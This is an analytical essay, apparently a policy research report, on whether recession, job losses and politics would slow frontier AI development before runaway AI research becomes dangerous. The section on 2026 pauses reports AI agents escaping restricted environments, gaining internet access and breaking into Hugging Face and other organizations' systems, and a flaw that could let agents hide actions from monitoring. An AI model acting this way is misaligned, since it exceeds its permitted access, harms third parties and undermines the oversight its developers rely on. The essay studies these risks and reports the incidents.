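| Below 40 | Both continue | Both gain |
| 40 to 60 | Both continue | Both lose, and would prefer a joint stop |
| 60 to 100 | One continues, the other leaves | The one that continues gains up to 40, the other loses 20 |
| Above 100 | Both stop | Both get 0 |

When the cost of racing is between 60 and 100, it is too expensive for two developers but still worthwhile for one. An economic shock that makes money scarce therefore drives out some developers before it ends the race. With five equal developers, the first would leave when the cost passed 24, the second at 30, the third at 40 and the fourth at 60. The last would continue until the cost passed 100.

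An economic shock can even help a developer that survives it. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning a race in which the winner gets 100 and the loser loses 20. If continuing costs each of them 30, each can expect to gain 10. A crash then raises the cost to 50 for the developer with a profitable parent company and to 70 for the one that has to borrow. The borrower leaves, because it would lose 20 by leaving but could expect to lose 30 by staying. Its rival is now certain to win and gains 50 after costs. Google, which can pay for research out of its advertising revenue, is an obvious candidate to be the survivor.

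A crash may also reduce the prize if it shows that customers will pay less for AI than investors had hoped. If the prize fell from 100 to 60, one developer would leave when the cost passed 40, and both would stop when it passed 60. A crash caused by disappointment with AI should therefore slow the race more than one that only makes borrowing expensive.

The game leaves out several things that could make developers stop sooner. In the game, they can always pay to continue, but a real developer can run out of money while it still wants to race. Coming second is also a loss in the game. If the loser instead kept a profitable business worth 20, the developers would race each other only while the cost was below 40, and neither would race at a loss. The game also excludes binding agreements, which would let both developers stop.

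It also leaves out the possibility that AI harms everyone, including the winner. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 200, whether one of them continues or both do. This gives them a stronger reason to agree on a stop, which both would now prefer once the cost of continuing passed 20. But without an agreement, both would still race until that cost reached 60, because stopping alone would not protect a developer from a disaster caused by its rival.

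### The rivalry with China

Governments are in a similar race, and they can make it cheaper for their own developers to continue. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States was leading in AI, China was second and "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no turning back". In his view, American developers protect the country from foreign AI as long as they keep a substantial lead, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports.

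By this reasoning, slowing down is dangerous. A recession that hurt only American developers would make officials more anxious to support them, since China could use the time to catch up. A worldwide recession would weaken the case for support somewhat, because Chinese developers would be short of money too.

China's government also wants to lead in AI, and in 2017 it set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should rely on its own AI technology, though he warned of unprecedented risks.

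Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Both descriptions come from the American side, and neither includes a limit on research. Such an agreement would restrict how armies use AI but would still allow both countries to make it more capable.

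Military use gives governments a reason to pay for AI even when nobody else wants to. A defense ministry buys what it thinks it needs to match an enemy, and its budget doesn't depend on consumer spending. Bessent also described frontier developers as the best defense against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which banks and power companies would still face during a recession.

The race with China can also lead to policies that hinder developers. Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centers abroad, because he thought China would end up with them. Two days later, Bessent said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that he had not discussed with the president how this would work. If Trump carried out the threat while states kept pausing construction at home, developers would have fewer places to build.

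### How much economic growth comes from AI?

A government that depends on AI for economic growth has a reason to protect the industry. Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of the growth in output. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*).

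Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. He guessed, very roughly, that this extra growth could have replaced about half of what the boom added. On that guess, AI investment accounted for about 46 percent of growth.

AI investment may be displacing home building and other construction. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent and investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 percent, while home building shrank by 3.3 percent. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that businesses in several regions couldn't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centers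 had been falling since the start of 2025. If companies had built fewer data centers, some of the workers and money would have gone into other projects. High interest rates and deportations also held back construction, so AI didn't cause the whole decline.

Imports reduce AI's contribution further, because a chip bought from Taiwan adds as much to American imports as to American investment. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips in the third quarter of 2026, so the two roughly canceled out. His comparison doesn't separate the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

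The import figures alone can mislead in the other direction. Kommersant's *Imports of AI equipment reduced US GDP growth by 1.5 points* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth that quarter. But the same equipment also counts as investment, so buying it did not shrink the economy.

AI probably supports American growth more through share prices than through equipment. *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Chinn, Econbrowser, 2026) cites an estimate that rising wealth caused about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025. Chinn calculated that if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, economic growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause that.

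The US government therefore has less to fear from a pause in buying foreign chips than from a panic among people who own AI shares, but news of a pause could cause such a panic. Politicians may also pay more attention to the headline growth figure than to what growth would have been without AI. Trump responded to the third-quarter figures by saying that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

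### Taxes after displacement

Individual income taxes bring in about half of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Corporate income taxes bring in only about a tenth, so a government that lets AI replace workers risks its main source of revenue.

Suppose a company employs an unmarried office worker for $100,000 a year. The federal government collects about $15,000 in payroll taxes from her and her employer, and about $13,000 in income tax. If AI replaces her and the company's profit rises by $90,000, corporate tax at 21 percent brings in about $19,000. The government loses about $9,000 a year and may have to pay her unemployment benefits. It loses more if competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers, or if the company spends the money on new equipment and deducts the cost from its taxable profit.

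The prospect of losing wage taxes gives finance ministries a reason to discourage AI from displacing workers, but that reason weakens once the workers have been displaced. Shutting down AI developers at that point would not bring back the lost taxes unless employers rehired people, and AI profits might be the best thing left to tax.

Governments could also receive some of those profits by owning shares in AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company and suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). A government that paid displaced workers from such a fund would have less money for them if AI companies failed.

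The US government already relies on AI companies for some of its research money. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD agreed to put more than $1 billion into the government's Genesis Mission science program while the administration was cutting federal research budgets, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD will invest more than $1 billion in Trump's science program* (2026).

### Would the government rescue AI companies?

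The Trump administration has shown that it will intervene for AI companies, but it has not promised to pay their debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centers, then withdrew the idea after criticism. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. That is a reason to expect the government to rescue the industry but let some companies fail.

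The clearest intervention so far came in November 2026, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump, less than two weeks after Huang had resigned amid a scandal. Trump said that keeping him was essential to the country's lead over China. Nvidia's shares soared, and Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and the former labor secretary Robert Reich warned that the episode could prepare the way for a bailout. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites the Washington Post as reporting that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to pressure the board. None of this cost taxpayers anything, so it is stronger evidence of Trump's interest in the industry than of his willingness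 to spend public money on it.

Trump has also considered buying into AI companies. He told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that when asked about those two companies, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Bessent has warned against a stake in Nvidia, according to Charles (2026), in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*.

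The government could plausibly fund AI developers through a crisis, because the administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest, about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, cost up to $8.9 billion. Anthropic spent almost exactly that much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The government could therefore keep one leading developer's computers running for about $18 billion a year, or less than 2 percent of what it spends on the military. Replacing the roughly $725 billion that the four hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026 would require a far larger program.

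If the government bought new shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer could spend the money on research. Buying existing Nvidia shares from investors might raise the share price, but Nvidia would receive no money. Either way, the government would be a referee with a stake in one of the teams, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News. A regulator considering limits on AI would know that those limits could reduce the value of the government's own shares.

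Governments can also support AI companies without giving them cash. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) calls this a "covert" bailout. Its main example is a bill that the Senate passed in November to make it easier to build power lines and other energy projects. It also notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, effectively exempted some data center debt from important rules. The White House asked agencies in November to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

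Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are right that looser rules lower developers' costs and make their debt easier to sell. But "bailout" is an exaggeration for a bill that would help solar farms and pipelines as well as data centers. Looser rules would help developers most before a crash, while lenders still wanted to lend. They would do little for a developer that needed cash after lenders had stopped lending.

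Bessent has set a limit on this kind of help. According to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, he told Congress in September that developers should be liable for what they build. That position is hard to reconcile with the White House's request two months later, so companies seeking help in a crisis might get different answers from different parts of the administration.

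A rescue on the scale of 2008 would need approval from Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027. Opposition to a rescue crosses party lines. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing one. Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, demanded "not one dollar more" for the industry as technology shares fell in November, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*. Horowitz gives a conservative argument that national security shouldn't oblige taxpayers to bail out companies that borrowed too much.

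Such promises might not survive a panic. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion plan to rescue the banks. The Dow Jones fell by 778 points that day, and the House approved a revised plan four days later. Legislators would find it easier to refuse an AI developer than a bank, because a developer doesn't hold people's savings. They would probably intervene if the developer's debts threatened the banks, but they could then rescue the banks and let the developer fail.

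### Reasons for governments to stop

Re-election matters most to politicians in democracies who face another election. The midterm votes against data centers were a warning to Republicans, but Trump cannot run again in 2028 and told reporters in November, "I wasn't on the ballot." Republicans who hope to win in 2028 have more to fear from high unemployment than he does. Bessent responded to the backlash by saying the industry should regain public trust so that it could build more, which treats public opinion as an obstacle to remove rather than a reason to slow down.

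Fear of unrest probably matters most in China, where voters can't remove the government and protest is one of the few ways to oppose it. In 2023, when the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 passed 21 percent, the government stopped publishing the figure for several months. But Chinese leaders could try to protect jobs without restricting AI research. They could order state-owned companies to keep their workers and limit the use of AI in offices, while letting developers continue to train better models.

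Supporting the unemployed strains government budgets most in countries that pay generous benefits and earn little from AI. Suppose a country about the size of France has 30 million workers, 3 percent of them lose their jobs, and each receives €20,000 a year in benefits. The government pays out €18 billion a year and collects less tax on wages, while much of the profit from AI goes to American companies. American unemployment benefits usually end after six months, so the US government would face less of this pressure by default, though voters could demand more support.

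European governments could respond by taxing AI or restricting its use. American developers would lose some customers, but they could continue their research. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do more, because frontier developers depend on their chips or chipmaking machines. But these countries earn a great deal from the AI boom, so cutting off supplies would hurt them.

The United States has the most reason to worry about financial stability, because so many AI companies, lenders and shareholders are American. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund finding that 14 deals since 2023 involved roughly $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt. These deals were tied to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. In many cases, a supplier invests in a customer, which then borrows to buy more from the supplier. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has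 about $50 billion of debt. Insuring $100 million of that debt against default recently cost about $13 million a year, so lenders saw a serious risk that CoreWeave wouldn't repay it.

Before a crash, these figures give regulators a good reason to slow the borrowing. But Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, reported in October that Bessent had dismissed the idea that the boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy. After a crash, the same concern for financial stability would push governments to support AI companies so that they could repay their lenders, and that support could keep the industry going.

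AI could also threaten banks directly. Several large American banks had outages in November 2026, and some customers withdrew cash. Bessent blamed updates that the banks had installed to protect against AI-enabled attacks. At a Senate hearing, Ruben Gallego asked a Treasury nominee what should happen if AI agents moving their users' money caused a bank run. She promised only to coordinate with other regulators. Such a run would probably lead to limits on what AI agents may do with bank accounts, and those limits would not restrict AI research.

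### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026 because of safety incidents, not economic losses. In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

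According to Axios, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race game, because each company gave up some progress without a guarantee that its rivals would stop too. Both were also in a good position to pause. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, and a developer loses about 4 percent of a year's work in a two-week pause, much less than it would lose by leaving the race.

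The companies also had strong reasons of their own to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so continuing can hurt the developer more than a short pause would. A recession doesn't create the same pressure to stop, because a developer that is losing customers may see a better model as the best way to win them back.

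Safety pauses can be short because engineers can fix the fault. During its pause, OpenAI blocked its models' access to the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training. Engineers can't fix a shortage of money, so a pause caused by a crash would last until investors, customers or a government paid for more research. Such a pause could be much longer than any in 2026, but the developer would try to end it from the start.

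OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

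## Would the economic damage come before AI became dangerous?

Economic damage would probably come too late to slow runaway AI development if AI keeps taking over research as fast as it did in 2026. It could come in time if each better model needs far more money and compute than the last, because developers would then have to sell AI to much of the economy first.

### The chain of delays

When a developer trains a model that can do most of a claims handler's work, the economic effects reach AI research only after passing through employers and workers, and then through investors or politicians. Nobody has measured how long this takes, but the steps in the example below add up to two years.

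| Step | Assumed delay |
|---|---|
| Employers adopt the model | 8 months |
| They cut jobs | 4 months |
| Spending falls or voters react | 5 months |
| A restriction or funding cut takes effect | 4 months |
| Frontier research slows | 3 months |
| Total | 24 months |

The last two steps could easily take longer, because most of the data centers due in the next year or so are already under construction. The early steps could be shorter, because investors and voters can react to expected job losses.

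Meanwhile, AI keeps improving. If time horizons double every 4 months, they grow 64-fold during the 24 months. If they double every 7 months, they grow about 11-fold:

2^(24/4) = 64

2^(24/7) ≈ 11

Suppose the first model has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. At the faster rate, the newest model at the end of the chain could complete projects that take a person about six months, or about one month if the slower rate holds.

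Whether the slowdown comes too late depends on how much more capable AI must be for its development to run away than to cause mass layoffs. Suppose layoffs begin when AI can complete one-month projects, and development runs away when it can complete 16-month projects. These thresholds are guesses. To get from the first to the second, the length of project AI can complete must double four times, which takes 16 months at the faster rate (one doubling every four months) and 28 months at the slower rate (one every seven). If layoffs take 24 months to slow research, the slowdown comes 8 months after development runs away at the faster rate, but 4 months before it would at the slower rate.

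The seven-month rate comes from METR, which developed the measure, and covers 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster since 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons at an 80 percent success rate were doubling every 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a later correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

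It is hard to know which rate holds now because the test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR considers longer measurements unreliable.

Growth in time horizons may also affect research sooner than employment. A time horizon is usually given as the length of task that a model completes half the time. An insurer can't let AI settle claims if it gets half of them wrong, but a researcher can have the same AI try ten ways to speed up a program and keep the one that works.

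### The "too late" objection

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over rapid job losses to win a ban on frontier research. One objection they consider is that this anger would come too late. Building a dangerous model faces fewer barriers than automating an economy, the objection goes, so AI could become dangerous long before businesses used it widely enough to provoke workers.

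Every insurer that wants to automate claims has to connect AI to its old software, satisfy regulators and decide who pays for mistakes. Hospitals and banks have to solve similar problems for themselves. But a frontier developer with the money and chips can start training without waiting for thousands of other organizations to change.

Sterri and Skjelbred reply that capable models need enormous investment, and investors will stop funding them unless they expect a profit. Developers therefore have to keep releasing products to show that the next investment will be profitable. If so, rapid automation would probably come before models could threaten humanity.

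The industry's finances give this reply some support. Jared Bernstein thinks AI companies need at least $2 trillion in annual revenue, which equals the pay of 25 million people earning $80,000 each. Some of that revenue could come from products that don't replace workers, but it is hard to imagine AI companies earning that much without large effects on jobs.

However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. Investors may need to believe that widespread automation is coming, but it doesn't have to happen before they pay for the next model. A developer could therefore reach the dangerous stage with money raised on expected profits.

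Developers can also increase their revenue without causing mass layoffs, as Anthropic did in 2026. In November, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. Only two said employees had lost their jobs to automation, according to HeadTopics' *Most AI Adoption Creates Value Through Productivity, Not Cost Cuts*. The customers more often valued AI for letting them do more work or improve their service than for cutting costs.

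About two-thirds of these customers said they had hired less because of AI, while ten had hired more. Reduced hiring harms job seekers, but it is less visible than layoffs and probably less likely to cause a sudden backlash. The sample is small, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product doesn't destroy jobs, but the findings fit the wider labor market.

A developer can also keep its best model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview but did not plan to release it publicly. The model led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks Anthropic reported, according to R&D World. A withheld model can't replace many workers elsewhere, but it can still help its developer's own researchers. Withholding a model means giving up sales, so a developer that needs money probably couldn't do it for long. But if research were moving very fast, a few months might be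 enough for AI to become dangerous.

The biggest problem for the business-case reply is that a developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, without persuading any other company to reorganize. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The developer gets faster research, which can attract investors before it brings in any revenue.

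### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it worked entirely alone. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

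These figures describe who does the work, not how much faster research goes. Suppose coding takes up half the time on a project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project still takes 55 percent as long as before, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of AI-written code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

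METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic Has Not Put the Brakes on AI* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. At twice the earlier pace, a 24-month chain of delays would allow as much progress as four years did before.

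This is the best outside evidence so far, but the public can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate covers well-defined tasks with easily verified results, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. In informal votes, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered those votes very weak evidence.

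Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a developer stopped adding researchers and compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Until progress reaches that stage, developers need growing budgets to keep speeding up, so investors and governments can hold them back by limiting money or chips. After that, freezing a developer's budget would no longer stop the acceleration.

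Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the return to research, the gain from better algorithms and the research gain from better AI multiply to more than 1. The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated the gain from better algorithms at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The research gain from better AI therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

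They estimated that engineers' productivity had actually risen by about 9 percent for each point that models gained. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, comes to about fourfold. At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

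On this estimate, AI research did not yet sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is probably too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point has been rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

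METR's later finding about Anthropic doesn't contradict the estimate, because AI can double the pace of research without making it accelerate indefinitely. Burtsev (2026) explains the difference in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* with a number for how much further improvement each improvement leads to, like the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. At 0.8, an improvement worth 1 leads to another worth 0.8, then 0.64, and the effect fades, while at 1.2 each round is larger than the last.

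In Burtsev's basic model, more money or compute speeds up progress without changing this number. A funding cut would therefore slow self-amplifying research without ending the amplification. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Improvements that spread between developers can push the whole industry past 1 even if no single developer has reached it. But progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, which can bring the number back below 1.

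### The slow ordering

In a slow scenario, mass job losses come before runaway AI development. Better models keep requiring larger data centers, so developers need more revenue every year and have to sell AI to employers across the economy. Experienced workers start to lose their jobs while people still do essential parts of AI research. That leaves time for a slump or new law to limit the money or compute that the research needs.

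Economic damage is more likely to come first if AI has to improve chips and factories as well as software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, or AI and robots build more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the software loop might take months and wider loops 5 to 20 years. Robots that could run a chip factory could probably do many other jobs too, so job displacement would be easy to notice.

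Waiting for widespread automation has a drawback even in this case. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who replied to Sterri and Skjelbred, warned that AI could pass a point of no return as more of the economy came to depend on it. This dependence makes existing AI hard to remove. A government could still stop developers from training better models while letting businesses keep the ones they have, but companies that expected to rely on the next model would oppose such a ban.

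Slow progress may also fail to produce a backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that workers unite against a sudden shock. If jobs disappear gradually, some people find new ones, politicians calm the rest with small concessions, and those who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills.

### The fast ordering

In a fast scenario, AI takes over most AI research while employment elsewhere has barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow range of abilities at first. AI would improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work with easily checked results, but more slowly at messier work. An insurer might still need most of its claims handlers when AI research no longer required many people.

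If AI sped up only some parts of AI research, the acceleration could end before it became dangerous. For example, training a model might involve two processes that use equal amounts of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI eliminated all the compute needed for that process, overall efficiency would only double. Research might also stall for lack of data or compute for experiments.

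Each new generation of models also takes time to build, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies as a central limit on the speed of any intelligence explosion. If each generation takes four months, developers could build six during a 24-month chain of delays. A four-month build time would rule out an overnight explosion, but six generations could still be enough for people to lose control of AI.

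Economic disruption would do the most to slow or stop runaway AI development if AI suddenly replaced workers across the economy while its developers still needed people for research. It would help least if AI sped up AI research before replacing many workers elsewhere.

### Which ordering is the world in?

| What to watch | Sign of the slow ordering | Sign of the fast ordering | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
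| Jobs of experienced workers | Losses spread across many industries | Little change | No gap like the one among young workers |
| Pace of AI progress | Slows when compute grows more slowly | Rises without faster growth in compute | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic |
| Research that AI does alone | Stays close to none | Grows quickly | None in Anthropic's measure |
| Research gain per point of AI capability | Stays below about 15 percent | Rises above it | About 9 percent, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate |
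| Best models | Developers sell them widely | Developers keep them for internal use | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April |

The evidence leans toward AI becoming dangerous before it does serious economic damage, because AI has sped up research at Anthropic before causing much unemployment. But this doesn't establish that research will run away, since most of the evidence comes from one developer, and AI still needs human supervision there. The economic damage would look more likely to come first if experienced workers began losing jobs in large numbers while research continued at about its current pace.

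A sudden surge in compute prices would be hard to interpret. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that prices should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, because each chip then does more valuable work. But prices would also rise if employers everywhere were buying AI to replace staff, or if moratoriums delayed new data centers.

It would be a mistake to wait until AI does all the research alone before acting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before that point. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University policy research center, concluded that it may be hard to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. It also found that the public depends almost entirely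 on what companies choose to disclose. Unemployment figures come out every month, but if AI research accelerated quickly, they would show little change until AI had already taken over most of the research.

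## Would a slowdown caused by economic disruption make AI safer?

Even if economic damage slowed AI development in time, the slowdown would probably make AI only a little safer, and it might make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers would have more time but perhaps less money, and progress could speed up sharply once investors returned. The delay would help most if people used it to win restrictions that outlasted the crisis.

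### Time for safety research

Safety researchers look for ways to keep AI under human control, for example by testing whether a model hides its actions from the people monitoring it. A slowdown helps them only if AI progress slows more than their own work does.

Suppose a crash lasts two years, and AI developers make only one year of normal progress in that time. If safety research continues at its usual pace, researchers do two years of work while AI advances by one. If their funding halves and their work slows in proportion, they do one year of work and gain nothing relative to AI development. If they lose three-quarters of their funding, they fall behind because they do only half a year of work.

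Their funding could fall steeply, because much of it comes from fortunes made in technology. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, got a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that relies mostly on a Facebook fortune (TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). In future, more of the money may come from AI shares. By one estimate, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, that would be $37 billion for all causes, or $18.5 billion if AI shares halved in value.

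TNW concludes that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies. It would shrink the money donors expect, but $18.5 billion is still about nine times what Coefficient Giving plans to give away in 2026, and only part of Coefficient Giving's grants go to AI safety. Donors could also give away a larger share of what they had left. A crash before OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares is the greater danger, because much of the new money might never arrive.

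Developers do a lot of safety research themselves, and a developer short of cash might cut that research before anything customers pay for. But cheaper chips would help universities and nonprofits, which can rarely afford large experiments.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. Researchers can't test a model before it is built, so they would mostly spend an extra year in 2027 on general safety methods. An extra year would probably help much more just after developers had built the first model able to do most AI research, but nobody can control when a recession happens.

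### A political opening after a crash

The campaigner Remmelt Ellen thinks the best chance to restrict AI companies would come after a market crash. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, he argues that executives would be too distracted and short of money to fight new rules, while journalists and the public would turn against them for wasting money. Artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families hurt by deepfakes already dislike the industry for different reasons. If they worked together, they might win limits on compute or laws that make developers pay for the harm their products cause.

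Ellen prefers this to waiting for an AI accident that frightens people into acting. Nobody knows when such an accident would happen, and one bad enough to persuade people would mean models could already do enormous damage. Even then, companies might raise money by promising safer versions. A crash would let campaigners act before many people had been hurt.

He concedes that a crash would not be enough without an organized movement, and that AI safety groups have little experience building one. One reader doubted there would be much outrage, and predicted that investors would accept their losses, larger companies would buy the failed ones, and people would go on using AI.

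The companies that survive a crash might also be harder to regulate later. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* notes that the dot-com crash removed the weaker internet companies, while Google and Microsoft later earned the profits that now pay for their AI.

When Ellen wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. Anthropic's operations have since begun generating cash, so it would be better able to defend itself in a crash. But money may protect developers less than he assumed. The industry lost nearly all of the November votes on data centers, even though it far outspent its opponents and no crash had weakened it.

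Past crashes led to new laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the dot-com crash and accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. These laws dealt mainly with accounting and banking, where failures had just cost people their savings. After an AI crash, Congress would probably start with data center debt and the deals between AI companies and their suppliers. Campaigners who also wanted limits on research would have to persuade legislators that the research was dangerous.

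### Would anyone believe the warnings?

Legislators would be hard to persuade after a crash. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that people would dismiss warnings about AGI as hype, partly because companies had used the danger to advertise how powerful their products were. Ellen also expects scepticism about AI to peak then, so the public would be least worried about losing control of AI at the time it was most willing to punish AI companies.

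*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that a burst bubble would at least mean more time to prepare, because it would show that today's large language models were not a short route to AGI. But that follows only if the bubble burst because the models disappointed people. Competition could also ruin investors while AI kept improving, as Furman and Krugman suggested. Warnings about AI would then lose credibility even though the danger had not receded.

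Safety advocates could make this worse by refusing to admit mistakes. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares such advocates to Elon Musk, who has predicted every year since about 2018 that Teslas would soon drive themselves. It also anticipates the excuse that AI would have advanced as predicted if safety measures had not held it back.

Advocates would do better to point to what AI has already done, because those facts don't depend on AI share prices. For example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

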